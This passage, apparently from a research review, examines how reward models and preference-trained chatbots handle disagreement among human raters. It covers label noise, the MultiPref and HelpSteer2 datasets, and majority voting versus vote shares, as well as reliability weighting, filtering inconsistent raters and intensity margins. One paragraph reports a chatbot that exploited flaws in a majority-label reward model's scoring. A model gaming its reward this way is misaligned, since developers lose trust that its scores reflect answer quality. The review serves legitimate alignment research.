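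A plausible explanation is that opposing labels cancel out. Suppose half the raters want blunt advice and the other half want gentle advice. Their labels on bluntness have no net effect. But if answers with bullet points win 55% of the time across both groups, those labels add up, and the model learns to favor bullet points.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with no swaps and 0.29 with 30% of the pairs swapped. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, but the model's ranking still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Two groups of equal size and consistency with opposite tastes would produce the same even split.

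Inconsistent labeling matters less when no other group consistently prefers the opposite answer. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of Wu's smaller model by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap shrank much sooner than the accuracy did, halving once Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for a larger one. Without a more consistent group opposing it, an inconsistent group can therefore still get its preferred answer ranked first, but by a smaller margin.

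### Does a head start last?

Preferences learned first may have only a temporary advantage. Once the model confidently ranks a comparison correctly, more labels of the same kind barely change the model, and most of the remaining change comes from comparisons it has not yet fitted. With enough data and training, only the pooled choice rates should matter.

There is good evidence that later training can undo the preferences a model learns first. Im and Li took models that had already learned a persona and trained them on the reversed labels. The loss fell faster than it did for a model without the earlier training. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the early steps of reversed training undid most of what the model had learned.

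Wu also found that close comparisons matter a lot, even in a single pass. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If models learned almost entirely from the clearest pairs, the opposite should have happened.

But some models never learn the harder preferences. Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of the same model and found that the one with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the one with 14 billion on the easiest 81%. Adding harder pairs beyond that point made the model worse. A small model may therefore fail to learn preferences that depend on subtle differences, however many people hold them, though the trend suggests that this matters less for larger models.

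Repeated passes over the same data are also a poor substitute for new labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) states that reward models tend to memorise mistaken patterns in noisy data. If a mild rater judged each pair once, a model that trains for long enough can fit every choice, including those the rater would reverse if asked again, instead of learning the rater's 60% preference.

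On balance, the reply seems right for large models with plenty of fresh data. Certain raters still have more influence than intense raters at the end of training, but this is due to their choice rates rather than the model learning their preferences first.

### Sixty simulated raters

A direct test would vary only how consistent the raters are. The closest to this is a small simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, by Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026). It used 60 artificial raters, in three groups of 20, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One group preferred concise answers and another preferred detailed ones, both with 85% consistency. The third preferred technical, formal answers of medium length, with 80% consistency.

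A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the three groups 41.2%, 56.2% and 40.3% of the time, which for two of the groups is below the 50% expected from chance. Separate reward models for three clusters of similar feedback raised the figures to 68.8%, 63.5% and 73.1%.

Gopinadh and colleagues don't say which figure belongs to the less consistent group. If the results follow the order in which they describe the groups, that group came last with 40.3%, only 0.9 points behind a group with 85% consistency. With about 80 test comparisons per group, chance could easily produce that difference. Whatever the order, at least one group with 85% consistency scored about 41% or lower, so consistency cannot be the main reason for the imbalance.

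The design could not have isolated the effect of consistency, because the groups also wanted different lengths and styles. The difference in consistency was also small, since a rater with 85% consistency has a pull of 0.35, against 0.30 for one with 80%. Even a perfect model would match the less consistent group's labels less often, because those labels are harder to predict.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only raters' consistency. *PrefMoE* (2026) increased the number of simulated annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of labels fixed, and found that models with a single shared network got worse as more conflicting criteria entered the data. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier labels produced worse reward models, but it added the noise to the whole dataset. A cleaner test would use two equally large groups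 of raters with opposite preferences, make one group more consistent, then repeat the training with the other group more consistent.

Such a test would also need realistic differences between raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference. If these rates are accurate and the odds of choosing each answer were the same on both days, people chose their favourite about 85% of the time when the preference was strong and 71% when it was slight. The stronger preference would then have about 1.7 times the pull of the weaker one, far less than the 4.5 times in the two-group calculation.

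Real raters may not divide into certain and mild groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme in a dataset about harmful content. Most annotators' judgements varied less than random answers would, but the amount of variation formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of unreliable annotators.

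## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: reward models trained on raters who disagree

Simulated raters disagree only as much as their designers choose. Studying real disagreement requires several people's labels on the same comparison, which are hard to find. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note that major public preference datasets either use one annotator per comparison or merge several annotators' labels into one. With *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously available only with merged labels. Most prompts in both datasets are real requests to chatbots.

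### How often annotators split, and why

Four annotators judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 comparisons. They either called a tie or said which answer was better, and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five annotators each, who scored every answer separately for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant.

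A comparison counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. The standard release of HelpSteer2 left out the comparisons with the most disagreement.

Annotators who want the same things can still split, because people are inconsistent. Four annotators with identical tastes who each chose the better answer 85% of the time would disagree on 48% of comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were about that consistent when their preferences were strong, so the 39% alone does not show that tastes differ.

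The better evidence comes from what the annotators disagreed about. The researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and defined ten categories for the causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more comparisons from each dataset, often assigning several causes to one comparison.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
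| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Neither is wrong, and sensible people could prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste rather than error.

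That seems right, but the shares are rough estimates. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They also coded only the comparisons that split the annotators. Many pairs of answers differ in length even when everyone agrees which is better, so the 38% may overstate how often length caused the split. A stronger test would check whether the same annotators kept choosing the longer answer.

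### What the reward models predicted

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Some learned from majority-vote labels and others from every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley–Terry models assigned to whichever answer they scored higher, which is always at least 50%, on about 500 new comparisons from each dataset.

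| Comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators split | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators split, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

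On MultiPref, the models were about as confident when annotators had split as when they had agreed. Training on every label lowered their confidence but left it about the same in both cases. On HelpSteer2, the models were only three or four percentage points less confident when annotators had split. A second type of reward model, which predicts each answer's score from 1 to 5, gave similar results. When it was trained on every label, the average gap between the two answers' predicted scores was 0.57 points when annotators had split and 0.68 when they had agreed.

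A calibrated model's percentages match how often people choose each response. If five annotators split 3–2, the calibrated prediction is 60%, a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. For a 4–1 vote, it is 80%, a gap of 1.39. The 79.8% in the table corresponds to a gap of 1.37, so the model trained on majority labels scored the average split about as a calibrated model would score a 4–1 vote.

Majority voting makes this kind of overconfidence hard to avoid. Suppose 60% of a large pool of annotators prefer A, and a developer draws five of them at random for each of many similar comparisons. A wins the majority vote 68% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77. If 80% prefer A, it wins 94% of the time.

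The models trained on every label have a different problem. They were roughly right about how much people disagree overall, but they could not identify which comparisons people would disagree on. Their average prediction of 66% for MultiPref's splits is not far off, since the calibrated predictions for four annotators are 50% for a 2–2 split and 75% for a 3–1 split. But their 67% for comparisons on which nobody rejected the winner is much too low. Zhang and colleagues call the verdicts "decisive", a word that fits the models trained on majority labels much better.

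The best fit under the log loss reproduces the vote share, so the loss does not cause this failure by itself. In principle, it makes little difference whether developers supply the share or the separate votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows, in work on image labels, that training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has the same expected objective as training on the full vote split.

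A more likely explanation is that the text of two answers gives few clues about whether people will disagree. Models had similar trouble in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which trained them on annotators' vote shares to detect sexism in Arabic comments. They ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones, barely outperforming a simple method based on word frequencies.

### The larger side, the more certain side or the longer answer

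A majority label goes to the answer that more annotators chose, which can widen a lead that raters who are certain already have. In the two-group calculation, answer A had 56.5% of the labels, but with random panels of five it would win about 62% of the majority votes. Majority voting also changes the Borda ranking that pooled training aims for, because an answer's rank then depends on how many opponents it beats and much less on the margins.

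The majority preference can depend on which annotators a developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd annotators on part of MultiPref and found that their majorities chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. Both groups still ranked six chatbots in the same order because the reversals cancelled out. This agreement is less reassuring for reward models than for leaderboards, because reward models learn from the individual comparisons.

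The last row of the table bears on intensity because it covers comparisons where raters had strong, opposing preferences. Their labels should largely cancel and leave a small gap, as with the iced and hot coffee, but the gaps were slightly larger than for splits in general. One possible reason is that when two answers are very different, people feel strongly on both sides and a reward model also scores the answers very differently. But there were only about 70 such comparisons in each dataset, and the increase was at most three points.

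Strong judgements can also go with broad agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) set aside one annotator's judgement from comparisons in HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, and kept only the comparisons where the other annotators agreed unanimously on the winner. The stronger the other annotators' judgements were, the more often the remaining annotator agreed with them. This suggests that intensity often marks a clearly better answer, but the test excluded comparisons where the other annotators disagreed, which matter most for whether intense raters dominate what models learn.

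The clearest evidence about surface features comes from AI judges. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref, and it picked a winner in 73.8% of comparisons where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. When annotators split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, it favoured those that suggested a solution or professional help over those that simply declined.

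The researchers then examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always scored the complying answer higher. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge scored that model lower in five. A developer who chooses to make a chatbot refuse whenever some users would object will therefore get a lower score, even though the annotators were divided.

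It remains unclear which side the reward models' choices matched when annotators disagreed. The models predicted individual annotators' choices correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so their preferred answer was not always the majority's. A direct test would check whether the model's choice in each split comparison followed the number of annotators on each side, the strength of their preferences or the length of the answers. Surface features seem more likely than preference strength to matter beyond the vote count, because length is the most common source of disagreement and earlier experiments found that reward models rely on length and formatting when labels conflict.

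Vote shares alone cannot settle whether intense or certain raters dominate. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same shares. A 60–40 split might come from two groups, each certain of its choice, or from one group whose members all lean slightly to the same side.

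Raters who are outvoted may also lose little. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether answers to locally contentious questions were acceptable, instead of asking which was best. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. The study attributes this to different cultural frames, but the 79% figure does not establish that, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent judgements at that rate would give about 80%.

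### Which raters, and what to do when they disagree

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how disagreement among raters affects the finished model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers on five-point scales. Raters differed in 85% of cases, but this counts any difference in ratings as disagreement, a much looser definition than picking opposite winners.

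The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

The raters' demographics made a modest difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. Models trained on liberal raters' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative raters' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. In each pair, the better-scoring model was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly. Women had rated the answers more toxic than men had, and liberal and White raters had rated them less emotionally aware. Raters who approve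 of most answers may give the model less to correct.

How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Compared with no training, the reductions in toxicity were:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

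Keeping every rating was therefore about 53% more effective than taking the majority rating. Part of the difference could come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement, for example, would leave only about 15% of the answers. But averaging leaves one rating per answer, as taking the majority does, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating.

A plausible explanation is that averages preserve strong minority complaints. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the one offended rater raises the average to 3 but leaves the majority rating at 2. Training on averages therefore lets the intensity of a rater's reaction directly affect what the model learns. It also gives more influence to anyone who habitually uses the ends of the scale.

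The rating scale had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for a choice between agree and disagree. Ali and colleagues interpret their results as showing that inclusive methods make models safer. The results support this for toxicity, where the minority's complaint is usually a reason for caution. They do not show that the models represent minorities better in general, and giving more influence to a minority that wanted blunter answers might increase toxicity.

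### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Some reward models are designed to predict disagreement directly. The best-known kind, which includes the model Siththaranjan and colleagues tested on jailbreaks, gives each answer an average score and a spread. Zhang and colleagues improved on this by training with ties and with the distinction between slight and significant preferences. Their model counts a predicted difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. It is trained so that its scores and spreads reproduce how often annotators gave each kind of label.

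The evaluation measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen split comparison as more divisive than one on which annotators agreed, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models, with a small score gap taken as the sign of disagreement, scored 44% to 49%. The new model reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which answer annotators preferred. A model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These gains would still leave many divisive comparisons undetected.

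Choices alone also don't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every score and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. For example, a score gap of 1 with a spread of 1 for each answer gives a 76% preference for the higher-scored answer, and so does a gap of 10 with spreads of 10.

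To fix this, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether it passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. The probabilities of passing each threshold are enough to determine both the score and the spread. Existing datasets lack these labels, so Fang and colleagues got them from other AI models.

A reward model trained on MultiPref with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 80.4% of comparisons right on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares got 71.7%. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, it did slightly worse than the Bradley–Terry model, at 58.2% against 59.3%. When the models were trained on HelpSteer3 instead, the one with DeepSeek labels did better on both tests, with 83.8% against 79.4% on RewardBench and 61.4% against 60.9% on PPE-P. A model that predicted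 a spread without the DeepSeek labels did about as well as the Bradley–Terry model, so much of the gain may come from DeepSeek's assessment of the answers rather than from modeling human disagreement better.

In the same experiments, reward models trained on majority labels produced larger score gaps than those trained on vote shares. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot, the majority-label model soon led it to exploit flaws in the scoring, which made its answers worse as measured by a stronger reward model.

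An average and a spread also cannot distinguish an answer that gets a wide range of reactions from one that half of people love and half hate. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the technique behind many image generators to predict score distributions that can have several peaks. The model refines random noise into a possible score, and repeats this many times to build up a distribution. The predicted distributions had several peaks more often when human annotators disagreed more.

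Halpern and colleagues instead train several reward models, aiming for the share of models that score an answer higher to match the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 3–2 for A over B, three of five models would score A higher and two would score B higher. In tests on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward models matched the annotators' votes better than any single model that always picks one side could. That baseline is weak, since a single Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60% preference through a small gap between the two answers' scores.

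None of these methods changes which raters prevail until a developer decides how to use the extra information. Wang and colleagues average the predicted scores when they need one number for ordinary training, which hides the separate peaks. A developer could instead penalise answers whose predicted scores vary widely, or set divisive comparisons aside. With several reward models, a chatbot could show users more than one answer, or give each side's preferred answer in proportion to that side's share of the votes.

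## Removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters

Developers can also deal with disagreement before training by deciding which raters and labels to trust, and at this stage they deliberately favour consistent raters. This makes sense when a question has a right answer. On questions of taste or values, the case for it depends largely on whether "consistent" means agreeing with other people or with oneself.

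### Screening, dropping and weighting

The simplest approach is to hire people who agree with the developer. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors for InstructGPT by having candidates flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then comparing their rankings with the researchers' own. The soft cut-off was 75% agreement on each task. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria for screening raters: agreement with experts and agreement between annotators. It says the second "ensures that the labelers are consistent in their feedback", but it doesn't, because someone with unusual tastes can answer the same way every time and agree with almost nobody.

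Developers also remove comparisons that ended in ties, because DPO needs a winner and a loser, and they often remove those that split the raters, as in the standard release of HelpSteer2. Alternatively, they can keep every rater and give some people's votes more weight.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the developers of current chatbots remove or down-weight inconsistent raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation for six families of models from five companies and found little about how the developers select annotators or filter their data.

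### Inferring reliability from agreement

Weighting votes by reliability is hard without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a solution for medical records, where observers can report different things about a patient and nobody knows the truth. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of videos labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, used their method in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely answer to each question from everyone's labels.
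2. Compare each rater's labels with those answers to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Work out the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

If there are two possible answers and a rater picks the right one with probability *q*, the rater's vote gets a weight of ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)). The weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0 for one who guesses at random.

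Removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters works well on factual questions. Suppose three careful raters are each right 90% of the time and four others guess. The majority of the seven is right 86% of the time. Removing the guessers raises that to 97%.

The method assumes that each question has one right answer and that raters who give a different one are mistaken. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes it as "a popularity contest for labels". On matters of taste, the method therefore favors the most common preference.

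Suppose ten raters judge 100 comparisons. In 50 of them, one answer is plainly better and everyone picks it. The other 50 each pair a blunt answer with a gentle one. Six raters always choose the blunt answer and four always choose the gentle one. All ten would give the same answers if asked again, but the six match the majority on all 100 comparisons and the four on only 50.

If a developer weights each vote by how often the rater agrees with the majority, the six raters get a weight of 1 and the four get 0.5. The weighted vote on blunt against gentle is then 6 to 2, so the split goes from 60–40 to 75–25 and the fitted score gap rises from 0.41 to 1.10.

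Dawid–Skene weighting reduces the four raters' influence further. They match the inferred answers half the time, as guessers would, so their weight is zero and the split becomes 100–0. A 75% cut-off for agreement would also exclude all four. If the cut-off applies to agreement with the researchers, as it did for InstructGPT, the raters who share the researchers' preference stay in, so researchers who liked gentle answers would exclude the six.

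Some systems also weight raters by their agreement with a model. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), a classifier that passes a quality check votes alongside the human annotators, and the weight of anyone who usually agrees with the consensus gradually rises towards the maximum. Product categories mostly have right answers, so the main danger is that the classifier reinforces its own mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025) applies a related idea to MultiPref, where many disagreements are matters of taste, by lowering the estimated reliability of annotators whose labels conflict with the preferences the model is learning. A rater with minority tastes could then lose influence because the model had already learned the majority's.

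### Agreeing with oneself

A developer can test consistency more directly by asking a rater the same question twice. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this especially for subjective tasks. Raters may reasonably disagree with each other on these tasks, just as people have different favourite ice creams, but each rater should give the same answer a week later.

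People don't always give the same text the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. On average, they repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another person's 66.7% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these texts, so both rates are probably lower than usual.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest looking at both how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another. If raters agree with themselves but not with one another, they probably hold different views. If they don't agree with themselves either, the question may be ambiguous or the labelling careless. This is a sensible idea, but their own test did not support it. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain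 the agreement rates, and the researchers often disagreed about which category a text belonged in.

Raters can agree with each other more than with themselves. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. A shared change in how they understood the task would produce that pattern.

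Repeating questions may also be better at identifying questions that people answer inconsistently than at identifying inconsistent raters. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, every rater's self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, and chance alone would produce much of that spread. With 20 repeats per person, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a check could identify someone who answers at random but could not rank ordinary raters.

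A precise check would create a different problem by removing ambivalent raters. In the two-group calculation, 30% of raters were certain and favoured answer A, while 70% leaned mildly towards B. Raters who are certain give the same answer about 90% of the time when asked twice, compared with 52% for mild raters. A cut-off of 75% would therefore remove all the mild raters, who are the majority, and A's share of the labels would rise from 56.5% to 95%.

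Filtering gives the certain raters far more influence than pooled training did. Even if they have as much at stake as their consistency implies, A's lead in average utility is 0.60, while the filtered labels would produce a lead of 2.94.

The same repeats would help the majority if the developer instead kept everyone and recorded each person's more frequent choice.

### Answers with no preference behind them

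The best argument for filtering is that some labels don't express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people had no opinion on a policy question but answered anyway, and gave almost unrelated answers when asked again months later.

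Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. Someone constructing a preference does make a judgement, but it depends on what comes to mind or how the question is worded. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings. They put mistakes, such as misreading the task, in a separate category. They advise dropping or down-weighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people are constructing preferences, and keeping genuine preferences even when they conflict.

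PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, contains some exact repeats. Researchers examined 44 cases where one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

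These examples are convincing, but the proportions describe 44 unusually inconsistent cases, not ratings in general. The classification also depends on the topic of the exchange, because two scores alone don't show whether a rater is indifferent or torn. Someone who wavers over a greeting probably has no preference, but a political answer may leave a rater torn. The paper's estimates of how common inconsistency is also vary widely. In its main table, 20% of similar pairs in PRISM have scores that differ by 15 points or more, compared with 55% in a robustness check that uses the same thresholds.

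### What filtering changed in PluriHarms

To see what filtering would do, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline, chosen so that people would disagree.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided this by the variance expected from random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly.

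The more consistent half of raters, those with the lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. If both halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

The effect on majority verdicts is less clear. According to the main text, filtering reverses the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five raters and used a rating of 50 to separate harmful from harmless. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The 18.6% figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

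Even 11.3% would matter for a safety dataset, but verdicts on borderline prompts are easy to flip. Using a random half of the raters would probably reverse some verdicts too, and the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

The ratio may also reflect a rater's strictness as well as their consistency. Two hypothetical people rate every prompt either 0 or 100 and would never change an answer. The strict one gives 100 to 75% of all prompts and to 90% of those about self-harm. The lenient one gives 100 to 25% of all prompts and to 50% of those about self-harm. Their ratios for self-harm are about 0.5 and 1.3, so the lenient person appears much less consistent. The bias could run the other way on a mild theme, so the overall effect depends on the mix of themes. Careful raters may also vary their ratings within a theme, since some prompts about self-harm are requests for help and others are requests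 for methods.

The results show that a filter that looks neutral can change the verdict, though they do not establish that wavering makes people lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted a person's ratio, so a developer could filter the raters, confirm that the remaining group was still demographically balanced, and not notice that it had become stricter.

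Whether stricter is better depends on the purpose. A developer who fears missing a dangerous request may welcome the added strictness, while a user with a legitimate question about self-harm may not. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve a reward model.

### Training on reliability-weighted labels

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested weighting on finished chatbots. Their method, RGPO, applies Dawid–Skene to the preference labels, with three possible answers for each comparison (A is better, B is better, or they tie). A rater's reliability is their probability of giving the inferred answer, averaged over the three possible answers. RGPO then drops every comparison whose inferred answer is a tie.

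For the rest, it multiplies the ordinary DPO loss by a weight:

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

H measures how evenly the reliability-weighted votes split, from 0 when they all favour one answer to 1 when they divide equally. Tie votes don't count towards H. A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. Disputed comparisons therefore have less influence but still count.

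The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on MultiPref. Both benchmarks use an AI judge to compare the trained model's answers with an older GPT-4 model's, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary vote, least confident labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Ordinary vote, with weights | 35.8% | 42.5% |
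| Inferred answers, no weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Inferred answers, with weights (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Huang and colleagues also tried a second model, a second dataset and two other training methods. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, usually by a few points. The improvement was much larger for SimPO, a relative of DPO that seems especially sensitive to noisy labels. SimPO training on HelpSteer2 with ordinary labels lowered Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO, it fell only to 25.6%.

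Most of the benefit came from the inferred answers, since weighting alone did almost nothing on one benchmark and lowered the score on the other. The biggest change from inferring answers was an increase in ties, from 12% of MultiPref's comparisons under an ordinary vote to 29% under RGPO. As a result, RGPO trained on far fewer disputed comparisons.

This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the reliability estimates themselves. The experiments don't include a version that drops the same number of closely split comparisons without estimating any rater's reliability. The HelpSteer2 results add to the doubt because that dataset has no rater IDs. Huang and colleagues instead treated each position in the list of labels as one person. They found systematic differences between the positions, but the improvement can hardly have come from identifying unreliable individuals.

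The method could also disadvantage some honest raters. Someone who calls a tie when most others see a winner gets a lower reliability score, even if the two answers seem equal to that person. The lowest scores in MultiPref mostly went to people who had labelled very few comparisons, too few for a stable estimate.

RGPO seems to produce better chatbots by the judge's standard. But most disagreements in MultiPref are about things like length and format, and neither benchmark measures whether people with minority tastes like the result. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls such splits "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

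### Judging reliability within groups

Comparing raters with others who share their views is one way to remove careless labels without removing those of minorities. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts the Dawid–Skene approach so that each group of raters has its own right answer. A rater who disagrees with the population as a whole but agrees with their own group keeps a high reliability score. In the example with ten raters, the four who like gentle answers would count as fully reliable.

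Ivey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other. As the groups disagreed on more questions, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three similar methods still recovered the larger group's views accurately but became steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's. NUTMEG recovered both fairly well. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid–Skene.

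With real raters grouped by traits such as age and race, the method helped models predict how each group would judge politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. It isn't always obvious how to group raters, and demographic groups may not match the differences in taste that matter.

Small groups also need many more labels. In the simulations, five labels per question were enough for 92% accuracy about a group that made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were too few for a group that made up 10%. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, so often no one from a group that small would judge a given comparison.

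## Asking raters how strongly they prefer: Llama 2 and HelpSteer2-Preference

An ordinary preference label is the same whether a rater found one answer slightly better or found the other one dangerous. The simplest way to bring intensity into training is to ask raters how strongly they prefer the answer they chose. Meta did this for Llama 2, a chatbot model it released in 2023. Meta's raters compared more than a million pairs of answers, choosing the better one in each pair and marking it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure".

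### A margin for strong preferences

As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, Meta's team converted each mark into a margin and subtracted it from the score gap inside the log loss:

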